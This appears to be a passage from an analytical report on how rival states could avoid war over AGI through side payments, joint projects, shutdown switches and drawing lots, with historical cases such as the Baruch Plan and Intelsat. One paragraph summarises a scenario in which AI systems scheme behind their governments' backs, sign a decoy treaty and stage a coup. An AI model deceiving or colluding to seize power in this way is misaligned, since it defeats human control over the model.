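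Promising the second state a large share also fails if each state thinks its rival is more careless. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 75 percent chance. Each then expects that going first would reduce the expected damage by 5 percent of 200, or 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. Each would want to go first even if an equal split were guaranteed. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium.

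The damage cancels out because Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy at that moment instead. If both states waited, they could do more safety research and reduce the risk. Fear of catastrophe could therefore lead them to agree on a pause, even though it does not stop either from rushing when it expects the other to deploy.

### Who would pay, and for what

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020, was an early proposal for sharing the gains from AGI. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became extraordinarily large. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, still use it as their example of deliberate sharing. Tan describes it as a treaty that could guarantee something to the state that comes second. But the original was a pledge by companies to benefit humanity in general.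 It didn't reserve a share for a rival government or require anything from one in return.

Some later proposals do attach conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews plans in which leading states would share AI resources and technology to persuade others to join a safety treaty. In one plan, a state would need certification, which it could get only by meeting the safety rules and restricting trade in AI products with uncertified states. The leading states might also gain by selling to a larger market.

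In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) focus on the billions of people who may miss out on AI's benefits, especially in what they call Global Majority countries. Most of these countries have no serious AGI project to give up. Helping them may be worthwhile for its own sake, but would do little to change the incentives of the state in second place.

The offers in *Sharing the AI Windfall* come closer to a side payment between rivals. The United States would give competitors specialised AI for defence. In return, they would stop some high-risk AI development and not steal American models. Allies that supply essential parts, such as Taiwan, would receive money and protection in exchange for secure supplies and stronger export controls. The United States could then use its more secure lead to slow down and work on safety.

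The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in 2026, recommends a deal between Washington and Beijing that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's writers want a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, China's gains would include access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. The United States would in effect give up part of its lead in exchange for China accepting the slowdown and the inspections.

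China might not think it needs such a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that China leads the United States in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and may not expect to fall behind in AI for long. One of the plan's creators replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But if each state expects to win, each will demand a lot of compensation for coming second and offer little to a rival that comes second.

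One ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, includes a side payment, but it goes to the AI negotiating for the state that comes second, not to the state itself. An American and a Chinese AI divide the resources of space, and the American AI gets most of them because its side is stronger. The Chinese AI has been pursuing its own goals and makes this deal behind its government's back. China's leaders receive a decoy treaty, and a coup planned by the two AIs later removes them from power.

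### Payments that strengthen a rival

American computing power would be attractive compensation for China, but it would also help China build AGI. The AI company Anthropic argues that the United States should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The company warns of a future in which authoritarian governments succeed because of American computing power and shape the rules for AI.

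The United States could limit what it gave. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests specialised models for purposes such as healthcare, or general models one to three generations behind the best. The United States could also provide computing power that runs existing models but cannot train new ones. These limits make the transfer less dangerous but also less valuable. The safest transfers, such as monitored access, are also the easiest for the United States to withdraw.

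Friedman sees a similar dilemma in *AI 2040*. The concessions that would attract China are the ones Washington would be most likely to reject. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

Strengthening the rival can still be worthwhile if the alternative is war. In the earlier worked example, A gained more by agreeing to limit its growing power than by fighting immediately. Giving B chips could have a similar effect by keeping B from falling too far behind. But if A expects B to accept second place without a fight, it has no reason to provide them. How willing the United States would be to provide chips or models would therefore depend partly on how seriously it took the threat of sabotage or attack.

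### The price of independence

A government that expects to lose its independence might refuse any payment, however large. A state that cannot defend itself cannot be sure of keeping what it receives. Its leaders may also believe they must not sell their independence, just as some people believe they must not sell holy land.

Suppose B values everything at stake at 10, with independence worth 8 and all the money it could ever receive worth 2. If B has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of everything, it expects 4 from fighting, more than money alone could give it. But B could also lose its independence in a war. If it received the full 2 in advance and could enjoy it whatever happened later, it would accept any settlement that gave it more than a 25 percent chance of staying independent.

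The leader could therefore offer security as well as money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests better missile defences, protection against biological weapons and verifiable commitments not to build certain offensive AI. It also mentions assurances about how the United States would treat another country's party leaders, who might have more to lose than their citizens.

Defensive technology has an advantage over a promise of restraint, because the recipient has it before the leader gains AGI. But the recipient would need to be sure that the technology contained no hidden flaw and that the leader's later weapons could not defeat it. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, a state like China could protect its independence. Money would then have to make up only for smaller losses, such as lower income and less influence.

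### Who gains at home

A payment that benefits a country as a whole may still leave powerful groups worse off. In *War as a Redistributive Problem*, Davis models a government that cares more about the group that gains from war than about the group that gains from peace. After either war or peace, the government can tax one group to compensate the other.

If the government can transfer value without loss, it always chooses peace, even if it cares a hundred times as much about the group that gains from war. Peace produces more value in total, and the government can pass some of it to that group. If enough value is lost in the transfer, the government may choose war instead. The losses might come from the cost of collecting taxes or from voters' anger at who receives the money.

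In Davis's example, a state has an even chance of winning a war. Winning is worth 8 and losing is worth 2, before subtracting a cost of 1 in either case, while a peaceful settlement is worth 6. The government gives the group that gains from war three times as much weight as the other group, but only 30 cents of every dollar it takes from the other group reach the favored one. The government therefore prefers war, although it knows the odds and nobody has broken a promise. Davis presents the money lost in these transfers as a cause of war that requires neither private information nor a commitment problem, so a perfectly binding treaty would not remove it.

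The losses have to be severe, however. By Davis's formulas, the government in this example would choose peace if more than about 32 cents of each dollar got through. Smaller losses also matter when states are unsure of each other's costs of war, because they can lead a government to demand more from its rival, which makes a refusal more likely.

Davis applies the theory to the American Revolution. British trade laws cost the colonists only about 0.6 percent of their income, but much of the burden fell on tobacco planters, and British taxes angered influential merchants. The colonies had few taxes or spending programmes they could have used to compensate either group. Modern governments have many more. If a deal with China required an American AI company to slow down, Washington could offer it tax relief or guaranteed contracts. Beijing would likewise need to compensate its own engineers and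 generals, who might gain nothing from money paid to the national treasury.

Voters might be harder to satisfy, because they could see a payment to a rival as tribute. Governments sometimes hide concessions for this reason. In 1962 the Kennedy administration privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis. A transfer of hundreds of billions of dollars, or of enough chips to matter, would be much harder to hide.

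## Shared access and joint development

Sharing the technology can keep the second state from growing much weaker, whereas a side payment compensates it for growing weaker. If both states have AGI, or control it together, neither gains much power to reopen old agreements, so they rely less on each other's promises.

In the earlier worked example, A and B could avoid war if A agreed to stop growing stronger once its chance of winning reached 80 percent, instead of continuing to 95 percent. Shared technology could also limit the shift in power by making B stronger. B would then depend less on A's promises, because it could win more by fighting if A broke them.

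*Rationalist Theories of War*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a declining state may fight to avoid a peace on bad terms, even if it does not expect its rival to attack later. A government close to building AGI therefore could not reassure its rival just by convincing the rival's leaders that it would never start a war.

### Ways of sharing AGI

States could share finished AI systems, so that each can use the best one as soon as anyone has it. A state with its own copy of the model would be safer than one with access over the internet, but would still depend on the leader for the next model. A promise to share AGI once it exists has the same weakness as a promise to pay later, because the leader could break it after gaining the advantage. To keep the power shift small, the leader would have to share each new model as it is built.

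States could also build AGI in a single project that they own together. No state would have to hand it over later, but the computers would have to be on some state's territory.

States could also each keep their own AI and agree not to go beyond a common limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty of this kind. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which could take new action only if both agreed. A technical body under the council would maintain the limits on AI research, development and deployment.

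Equal votes would keep either state from using the council against the other, but could also cause deadlock. The council also approves challenge inspections, and if the consensus rule applies to them, a government could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

An agreed limit requires states to transfer the least technology. This matters because, as Karl Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but also tends to make it better able to attack.

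### Atomic energy in 1946

The closest precedent for these plans is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how influential people in the US government seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly on the atomic bomb.

In December 1945 Stalin agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American policy, the secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. The committee turned to a group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants completed what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report in March 1946.

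The consultants thought inspections alone could not stop a state from secretly making bombs. They proposed a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and carry out all work with military uses. States would close their own dangerous plants but could still run power stations, using material that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn back into bomb fuel.

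Oppenheimer's group also prepared for the plan to fail. The authority would spread its plants across many countries in a "strategic balance". If the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, none would have a large head start, which would limit the shift in power. The plan still relied heavily on goodwill. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the plan's enforcement depended on transparency and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators.

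President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). His version gave private companies a larger role and added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. No member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan for a complete ban. States would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

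Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would first have to allow a survey of its resources, while the United States would give up its bombs last. Washington could therefore learn a great deal and then stop before it had given up much. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. He said Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would lose its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building any.

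Inspections posed a similar problem. Inspectors who saw enough of the Soviet Union to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned where American aircraft should strike. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the United States without seeming like an existential threat to the Soviet Union.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which mattered less. Wallace and others pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the rest could go to war over it whatever the Council decided. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, in effect vetoing it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

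### How far distrust explains the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The disputes over stages and inspections fit Powell's argument well. Who went first would have mattered much less if both governments could have bound themselves to complete the process. If the United States could have bound itself not to attack, a map of Soviet plants would have been harmless.

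Other obstacles had little to do with promises. After August 1945, Stalin was determined to build a bomb. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and modern industry.

Both governments therefore expected to do well without an agreement. That is closer to Fearon's problem of conflicting estimates than to a commitment problem. Some American officials also hoped to use the bomb to win concessions in other disputes. By mid-1946 the US administration had given up on international control and was negotiating only for propaganda.

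Personal ambition and domestic politics made matters worse. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the Baruch Plan. They think it would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength. Two equally strong states could have disarmed step by step, which suggests an agreement to share AGI would be easier to reach before either side has it.

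Enforceable promises would have removed the dispute over who went first, but they probably would not have been enough. Stalin's views are harder to establish than Truman's because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Gromyko's account is consistent with Stalin wanting the bomb on any terms or seeing no prospect of a fair exchange.

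The failure led to an arms race but not to war, although the United States was about to lose its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Washington to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute American restraint partly to a public tired of war and partly to overconfidence about the country's lead. They think reliable information about Soviet progress could have provoked a war. If so, peace lasted partly because the Americans did not know how soon their advantage would end.

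### Proposals for a joint AGI project

Many proposals for a joint AGI project are modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 news report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had backed a €100 billion "CERN for AI". The paper itself proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

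Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a different precedent, on the grounds that most uses of AGI will be commercial. Intelsat, founded by the United States and its allies in 1964, was an international organisation that built and owned a global network of communications satellites. Its members invested money in return for satellite service, profits and technical information.

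Intelsat gave its members votes according to how much they used the system. The United States started with about 60 percent, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, a further 8.5 percent was enough for some of these decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

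The United States had also promised to renegotiate the terms later, and it did. Under the agreements that took effect in 1973, it accepted a limit of 40 percent of the votes, and the American company that managed the system lost that role. A leading state therefore gave up control of an important technology, as it had expected to. But satellites did not let the United States impose its will on its partners, and it still needed them to build ground stations or allow others to build them. If it had AGI, it might not need partners in the same way.

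Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training frontier models outside the project.

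The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree.

The founding countries would also share custody of the models. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has produced AGI.

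A country outside the project could receive shares, cheap access to AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it would have to stop training frontier models. Members would cut off AI-related trade with any country that refused, and a member that left to train its own models would presumably face the same penalty.

This plan divides power more between the United States and its allies than between the United States and China. Forethought assumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder. China could join later and buy shares, but only 23 percent would be for sale to later members. If China stayed out, the project could increase the American-led side's advantage, and China would have to rely on the promise to respect its sovereignty. Mueller suggests that even a group without China might reassure Beijing somewhat, if Beijing expected America's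 allies to restrain Washington.

Bostrom considers wide ownership of AGI companies more practical than a project modelled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. Governments could buy shares without first agreeing on a new organisation, though the shares might give them little control over how the AI is used.

### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think that rivals could agree to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, without sharing their models or limiting how capable those models become. The two are now so similar that inspectors would need to see algorithms, data and plans to tell them apart, which would expose military and commercial secrets.

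Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would have to include more than the United States and China, because other governments and private developers also have significant capabilities. Members might put cryptographic marks in their military AI or run it on separate hardware. Each would keep its own models rather than place them in joint custody. The detailed rules would need further study.

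Long-range missiles show how such differences can arise. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space rockets in much the same way. They later moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack but kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

The cartel's main penalty would be exclusion. Members would supply advanced military AI and security guarantees only to countries that followed the standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear technology, used a similar rule to deny India sensitive technology until 2008. But exclusion would not deter a member that expected to have its own AGI within months.

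### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments were discussing much more modest forms of sharing in late 2026. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to support outside testing "where appropriate". They set no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

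Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

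These initiatives would share warnings and perhaps safety standards. As announced, they would not give any state access to a rival's models or computing power, or a vote on how the rival used them.

### Breaking out

A member of a joint project could take what it had learned and race alone, which arms control experts call breakout. Suppose two equal partners share the benefits, worth 10 in the earlier worked example. Each expects 5 from the project and 4 from a war. If a partner breaks out successfully, it gains a decisive advantage before the other can respond and takes all 10. If it fails, the two fight on even terms. Breakout is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in six, because 1/6 × 10 + 5/6 × 4 = 5. If war would destroy half of the benefits, failure is worth only 2.5, and the chance must be above one in three.

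Sharing knowledge can make breakout easier, because a state that was far behind could now race. But its partner has the same knowledge and can race too. If they also have equal computing power, the main advantage of breaking out is the time before the partner notices. On Gan's growth curve, this advantage grows as AGI approaches, because each month then brings much more progress.

Vaynman and Volpe reach a similar conclusion about their cartel, which could work only if no member could keep a lead secret for long and cheating brought a limited advantage. In particular, a state that reached AGI first must not be able to eliminate its rivals. The cartel would therefore be least useful in a winner-take-all race.

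Partners cannot take back knowledge once they have shared it. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, supported publication to justify the project's cost and to set limits on what others could reveal about atomic energy. He also wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that it helped the Soviet programme. Groves removed a reference to an unexpected reactor problem from the second edition, but Soviet officials found it by comparing the two editions.

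Computing power is easier to divide than knowledge, so a joint project can at least prevent one member from keeping most of the computing power if the project breaks down. Oppenheimer's group wanted to balance atomic plants between states for this reason. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have as many of the data centres as the other eight founders combined. The shutdown switches could cancel this advantage, but only if they still worked after American forces had taken over the data centres. If each founder could use the switches alone, any of the nine could threaten to stop the project during an unrelated dispute.

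A partner might also break out only because it expected the other to, as in the stag hunt. Mueller notes that rewards tend to work best when they continue as long as the recipient behaves well. A joint project can reward its members this way while each new model is better than the last. Once a member has a model that can build its own successors, it loses much less by leaving.

### The cost of an armed peace

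Members of a joint project would have to pay for guards, cyber defences, spare data centres and weapons for as long as the project lasted, to deter each other from seizing it. In *Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) counts such costs of peace as a separate cause of war, alongside indivisibility, private information and commitment problems. Coe (2012) likewise argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that peace sometimes leaves both sides worse off than war.

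Powell's limit on such spending, which is the amount that war would destroy, applies when attacking first brings no advantage. But a state that builds up its forces and attacks may have an advantage over one armed only for defence, and war then becomes attractive at a lower level of spending.

Suppose two states share equally in a joint project that produces benefits of 100 a year, and war would permanently destroy a fifth of those benefits. If each state spends 6 a year on deterrence, it has 44 left. The winner of a war would keep the remaining 80 and have no one left to deter, so if attacking first gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.55 × 80 = 44 a year to it. Each state therefore prefers war once it has to spend more than 6 a year on deterrence. If attacking first brought no advantage, each could spend up to 10 before preferring war.

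Shutdown switches could make the project cheaper to protect. If they ensured that an attack destroyed half the benefits, attacking would be worth only 0.55 × 50 = 27.5 a year. Each state could then spend up to 22.5 on deterrence before war became more attractive. Like the destructiveness of war in Powell's model, the switches would leave less for the winner.

Powell treats wars fought to escape the cost of deterrence as a kind of commitment problem, even though they require no shift in power. If both states could bind themselves not to attack, they could stop paying for deterrence. Without that ability, even an equal division could fail because it would be too expensive to defend.

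Defending a share of AGI could also become more expensive over time. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are much less useful to a state once it can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. A state might therefore have to keep improving its AI just to protect its half. An agreed limit could slow this spending and would leave no single project to seize, but each state would still need enough spare computing power to catch up if the other broke the limit.

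## Deciding by lot who gets the prize

Partners in a joint project must guard their shares for as long as the project lasts. If they drew lots for the whole prize instead, they would have no shares to guard, and both would prefer the draw to a war with the same odds. But as Powell pointed out, the loser gets nothing and can still fight. Whether the loser would fight depends on how much stronger the prize makes the winner, and how soon.

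Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each state would lose 0.2 by fighting, whether or not it won. They draw lots and B loses. Accepting the result gives B nothing, while fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so B breaks the deal. Now suppose the prize immediately makes its owner stronger. If this raises A's chance of winning a war above 0.8, B's chance falls below 0.2, and B would lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain. B then accepts the result even without a court or treaty to enforce it.

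If the prize gives the winner of a draw power immediately, the winner can therefore use that power to enforce the result. In the earlier worked example, a shift in power like this led to war because the rising state could not promise to restrain itself later. The winner of a draw doesn't have to promise anything, and each state accepts the risk of losing beforehand because it might win.

This result holds only if losing a war does the loser serious harm. In Powell's version, fighting damages only the prize, so even a 1 percent chance of winning it is worth fighting for. Real defeats do other harm, but a government that expects the winner to destroy it anyway has little more to lose. If A could use its new power to take something else worth 1 from B, B would fight unless A's chance of winning were above 90 percent. B is also less likely to accept the outcome if attacking does it little harm.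 If B lost only 0.05 by attacking, it would give up only if A's chance of winning were above 95 percent.

### Coin tosses in the laboratory

In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2014) tested whether people would agree to a binding draw. In their experiment, 180 students played in pairs for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, an experimental currency worth 4 cents a franc. In half the sessions, the two players could agree to toss a fair coin for the prize. If either refused, both spent money on a contest. Spending more raised a player's chance of winning, but neither player got the money back.

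Some pairs were nearly equal, with each franc from the stronger player counting 1.5 times as much as one from the weaker. If both played as well as they could, the contest would be worth 36 francs to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker. The coin toss was worth 50 to each, so both should have chosen it. In other pairs, the stronger player's francs counted four times as much. The contest was then worth 64 francs to the stronger player and 4 to the weaker, so the stronger player should have refused the toss.

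The nearly equal pairs fought in 40 percent of rounds instead of never, and the unequal pairs fought in 63 percent instead of always. The stronger player usually started the fight. One possible reason for the mistakes is that the wrong choice cost the stronger player only 14 francs on average. Even so, after subtracting what they spent on fighting, nearly equal pairs kept an average of 76 francs of the prize when they could toss a coin and 45 when they could not. For unequal pairs, the averages were 76 and 55.

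A weighted coin would have suited the unequal pairs better. Both players would have gained from any draw that gave the stronger one between a 64 and a 96 percent chance of winning. Kimbrough and colleagues note that a coin that benefits both sides exists for every costly conflict, but they offered only a fair one. They also made the result binding, so the experiment shows who will agree to a draw, but it doesn't test whether the loser would accept the result voluntarily.

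Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues studied non-binding coin tosses in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (2013). Their 198 students also played in pairs for 100 francs, but the players in each pair were equally strong. After the toss, either player could reject the result and start a contest, which was worth about 25 francs to each. A loser who cared only about money should therefore always have rejected the result.

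The researchers tried three versions. In one, every pair saw the result of a toss. In the other two, the toss took place only if both players asked for it, and it was either free or cost each player 5 francs.

| | Pairs that had a toss | Losers who accepted it | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic toss | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Optional, free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Optional, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

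Losers were more likely to accept the result when both players had paid for the toss. The researchers favour the explanation that paying showed a willingness to cooperate, and that people who did not intend to accept a loss were less likely to pay. But the fee put off so many pairs that it led to more fighting overall.

These results make draws look more reliable than they would be between rival states. Each pair played 30 rounds, so a player who lost one toss could expect to win about half of the later ones. If both always accepted the result, each would average 50 francs a round instead of 25. A state that lost a draw for AGI might never get another chance. The main analysis omits the last round, which most resembles a single draw, because the students behaved differently near the end of the game. Including it did not change the overall results.

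Neither experiment made the winner of a toss stronger, so neither shows whether rivals would honor a draw for a source of power without outside enforcement. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) model conflicts in which fighting changes later bargaining power. Like Tingley, they argue that caring more about the future can make people more likely to fight.

Five pairs in the version with a fee never tossed the coin but still kept more than 90 of every 100 francs, because they spent so little on their contests. Two equally strong players who each spend a franc have the same chances as in a coin toss, so their contest works as a cheap lottery. The contest itself decides who gets the prize, so the loser has no separate coin toss to accept or reject.

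Payments can also make fights less expensive without preventing them. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), Kimbrough and Sheremeta found that 87 percent of the savings from binding payments came from avoiding conflict. When payments were not binding, that share fell to 39 percent, and the rest came from players spending less on the fights that still happened.

### Draws and turns outside the laboratory

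People use draws to settle real disputes. Some places decide tied elections by tossing a coin. The auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's once played rock-paper-scissors for a contract to sell $17.8 million worth of art. But courts can enforce an election result, and an owner can give the art to the winner, so the loser has little to gain by resisting.

The Mafia families that Fearon mentions could not ask a court to enforce the lotteries they used to allocate construction contracts. But a family could survive without any single contract, and if it lost one it could hope to win another, much like the students who played 30 rounds.

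Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields suggest that the oracle at Delphi played a similar role in ancient Greece. Evenly matched cities could accept its unpredictable rulings instead of fighting, while a much stronger city would have had less reason to. By the third century BCE, after Greece had become more unified, people consulted the oracle mainly on religious and personal matters. This change fits the theory, but the cities' loss of independence could explain it just as well.

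Armies have also agreed to settle battles by single combat between champions. This is less destructive than a battle but leaves the losing army intact. In the *Iliad*, the Greeks and Trojans agree to let a duel between Menelaus and Paris decide the war. Menelaus gets the better of Paris, but the truce breaks down and the war continues.

Taking turns avoids leaving one side with nothing. France and Spain alternate every six months in governing Pheasant Island, a small uninhabited island in the river between them. Neither could use its six months to become strong enough to keep the island, and neither would gain much by keeping it.

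Taking turns is harder when the prize is real power, because the first holder may not hand it over. After Israel's 1984 election, Shimon Peres and Yitzhak Shamir agreed to serve as prime minister for about two years each, and Peres handed over on time. In 2020 Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz made a similar agreement with Netanyahu going first, but their government collapsed before Gantz's turn came. States could take turns with AGI only if each turn were too short for the holder to make itself unbeatable. They could draw lots for the first turn, but if the first holder could keep AGI, the draw would decide who gets the whole prize.

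### How a draw for AGI might work

No government appears to have offered to draw lots for AGI, and none of the plans for payments or joint projects described earlier includes a lottery. A draw may still be possible, but nobody has worked out the details in public.

Neither state would have AGI yet, so they could not draw lots for AGI itself. They could draw lots for the right to build it first, with the loser agreeing to stop its own project. Or they could build it together and draw lots for control of the finished system.

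The two governments could run the draw without a referee. Each could secretly choose a number from 0 to 99 and seal it in an envelope. They would then exchange envelopes, open both, and add the numbers. To give A a 60 percent chance, they could agree that A wins if the last two digits of the sum are below 60. A government that chose its own number at random could be sure that the other had not rigged the result.

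Agreeing on the odds would be harder. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein design rules for software agents whose goals conflict. Under their rules, the agents toss a fair coin even if one cares much more about winning than the other, because the world stays as it is if they fail to agree. But if two states in an AI race fail to agree, the race continues, so the state that is ahead will want better than even odds. If both think they are ahead, there may be no odds that both would accept.

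The most dangerous period would come after the draw, because winning the right to build AGI would not make A stronger until A had built it, which might take years. In the illustration, B would still have a 40 percent chance of winning a war during that time, and attacking would still be worth 0.2 to it. The result of the draw would be self-enforcing only once A had AGI and was strong enough to make an attack hopeless.

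B could easily lose more than 0.4 in a nuclear war, in which case it would not start one even before A grew stronger. B might still try sabotage. Suppose B would lose 0.05 by covertly attacking A's data centres, and the attack would have a 20 percent chance of stopping the project and reopening a race that B would win 40 percent of the time. The attempt is worth 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03, so B makes it even though it will probably fail. B could also go on building AGI in secret.

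Holding the draw later would shorten this period. But by then one state might be clearly ahead and refuse even odds, as the stronger students often did. The loser would also be closer to building AGI, so it could finish sooner if it broke the agreement.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that agents with conflicting goals should first do the work that helps both, and toss a coin only when their goals diverge. In one of their examples, two agents want to move the same block to different places, but both also want to swap two other blocks. If they swap those together before tossing the coin, each can expect at least three times as much as from tossing it at the start. Two states could likewise do safety research together and draw lots later for control of AGI. But the joint research would give the loser much of the knowledge it needed to continue alone.

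The winner, A, could also pay the loser, B, to wait. Suppose B's chance of winning a war falls steadily from 40 to 20 percent over ten months as A's project advances. The value to B of attacking then falls from 0.2 to zero, or by 0.02 a month. If A pays B slightly more than 0.02 each month, B always gains more from the remaining payments than from attacking. A has reason to keep paying, because B would attack if the payments stopped.

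B ends up with about 0.2 and A with 0.8, and neither has to trust the other for long. But if A's power jumps at the very end, attacking is still worth 0.2 to B until then. A's last payment would have to be at least 0.2, and B could take it and attack anyway.

A draw is in one respect easier to enforce than a promise that the winner will pay the loser after victory. The loser of a draw is bound only until the winner becomes strong enough to defend the prize. The two states are still close in strength during that time, so the winner can inspect the loser's data centres and retaliate if it finds a secret project. A promise of payment must bind the winner indefinitely, when nobody may be able to force it to pay. But a draw requires the loser to accept much more, because it will have staked its independence on the result if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage.

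### A certain share or a chance of everything

If promises could be trusted, the choice between a share and a draw would depend on how much each further part of the prize was worth. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that each further part is worth less than the one before. Half the prize for certain is then worth about 0.71 and an even chance of the whole prize is worth 0.5, so both states prefer to share. If the value of a share is instead its square, as in the earlier example of states that like risk, both prefer the draw.

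Income from AGI probably belongs in the first group, because a country that has already paid for good hospitals and comfortable pensions gains less from the next trillion dollars. Safety from domination probably does too, since a government that mainly wants to survive needs only enough power to deter an attack. Military superiority may belong in the second group if half the capability needed to disarm a rival is nearly useless.

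A government that wanted its values to shape as much of the future as possible might care equally about every part of the prize. It would then be indifferent between half the prize and an even chance of all of it. If it had any doubt that its rival would hand over the half, it would prefer a reliable lottery.

Distrust can also change which option a state prefers when each further unit of the prize is worth less than the last. With the square-root values, a promise of half the prize beats a fair draw only if the winner is more than 71 percent likely to keep it. A state that expected a rival with AGI to break its promises might prefer the draw, though it would have to consider whether the rival would accept losing the draw.

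Fearon doubts that many leaders would want to gamble like this. He compares a leader who likes risk to a compulsive gambler who keeps accepting bets until he has lost his state and his regime. A single draw for AGI could have the same result. Leaders may also dislike a draw more than their citizens do, because a leader who loses AGI that way is unlikely to stay in office. The states could reduce the risk by first dividing what they can share, such as money or defensive technology, and drawing lots only for the rest.

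### Draws and simulated wars between AI systems

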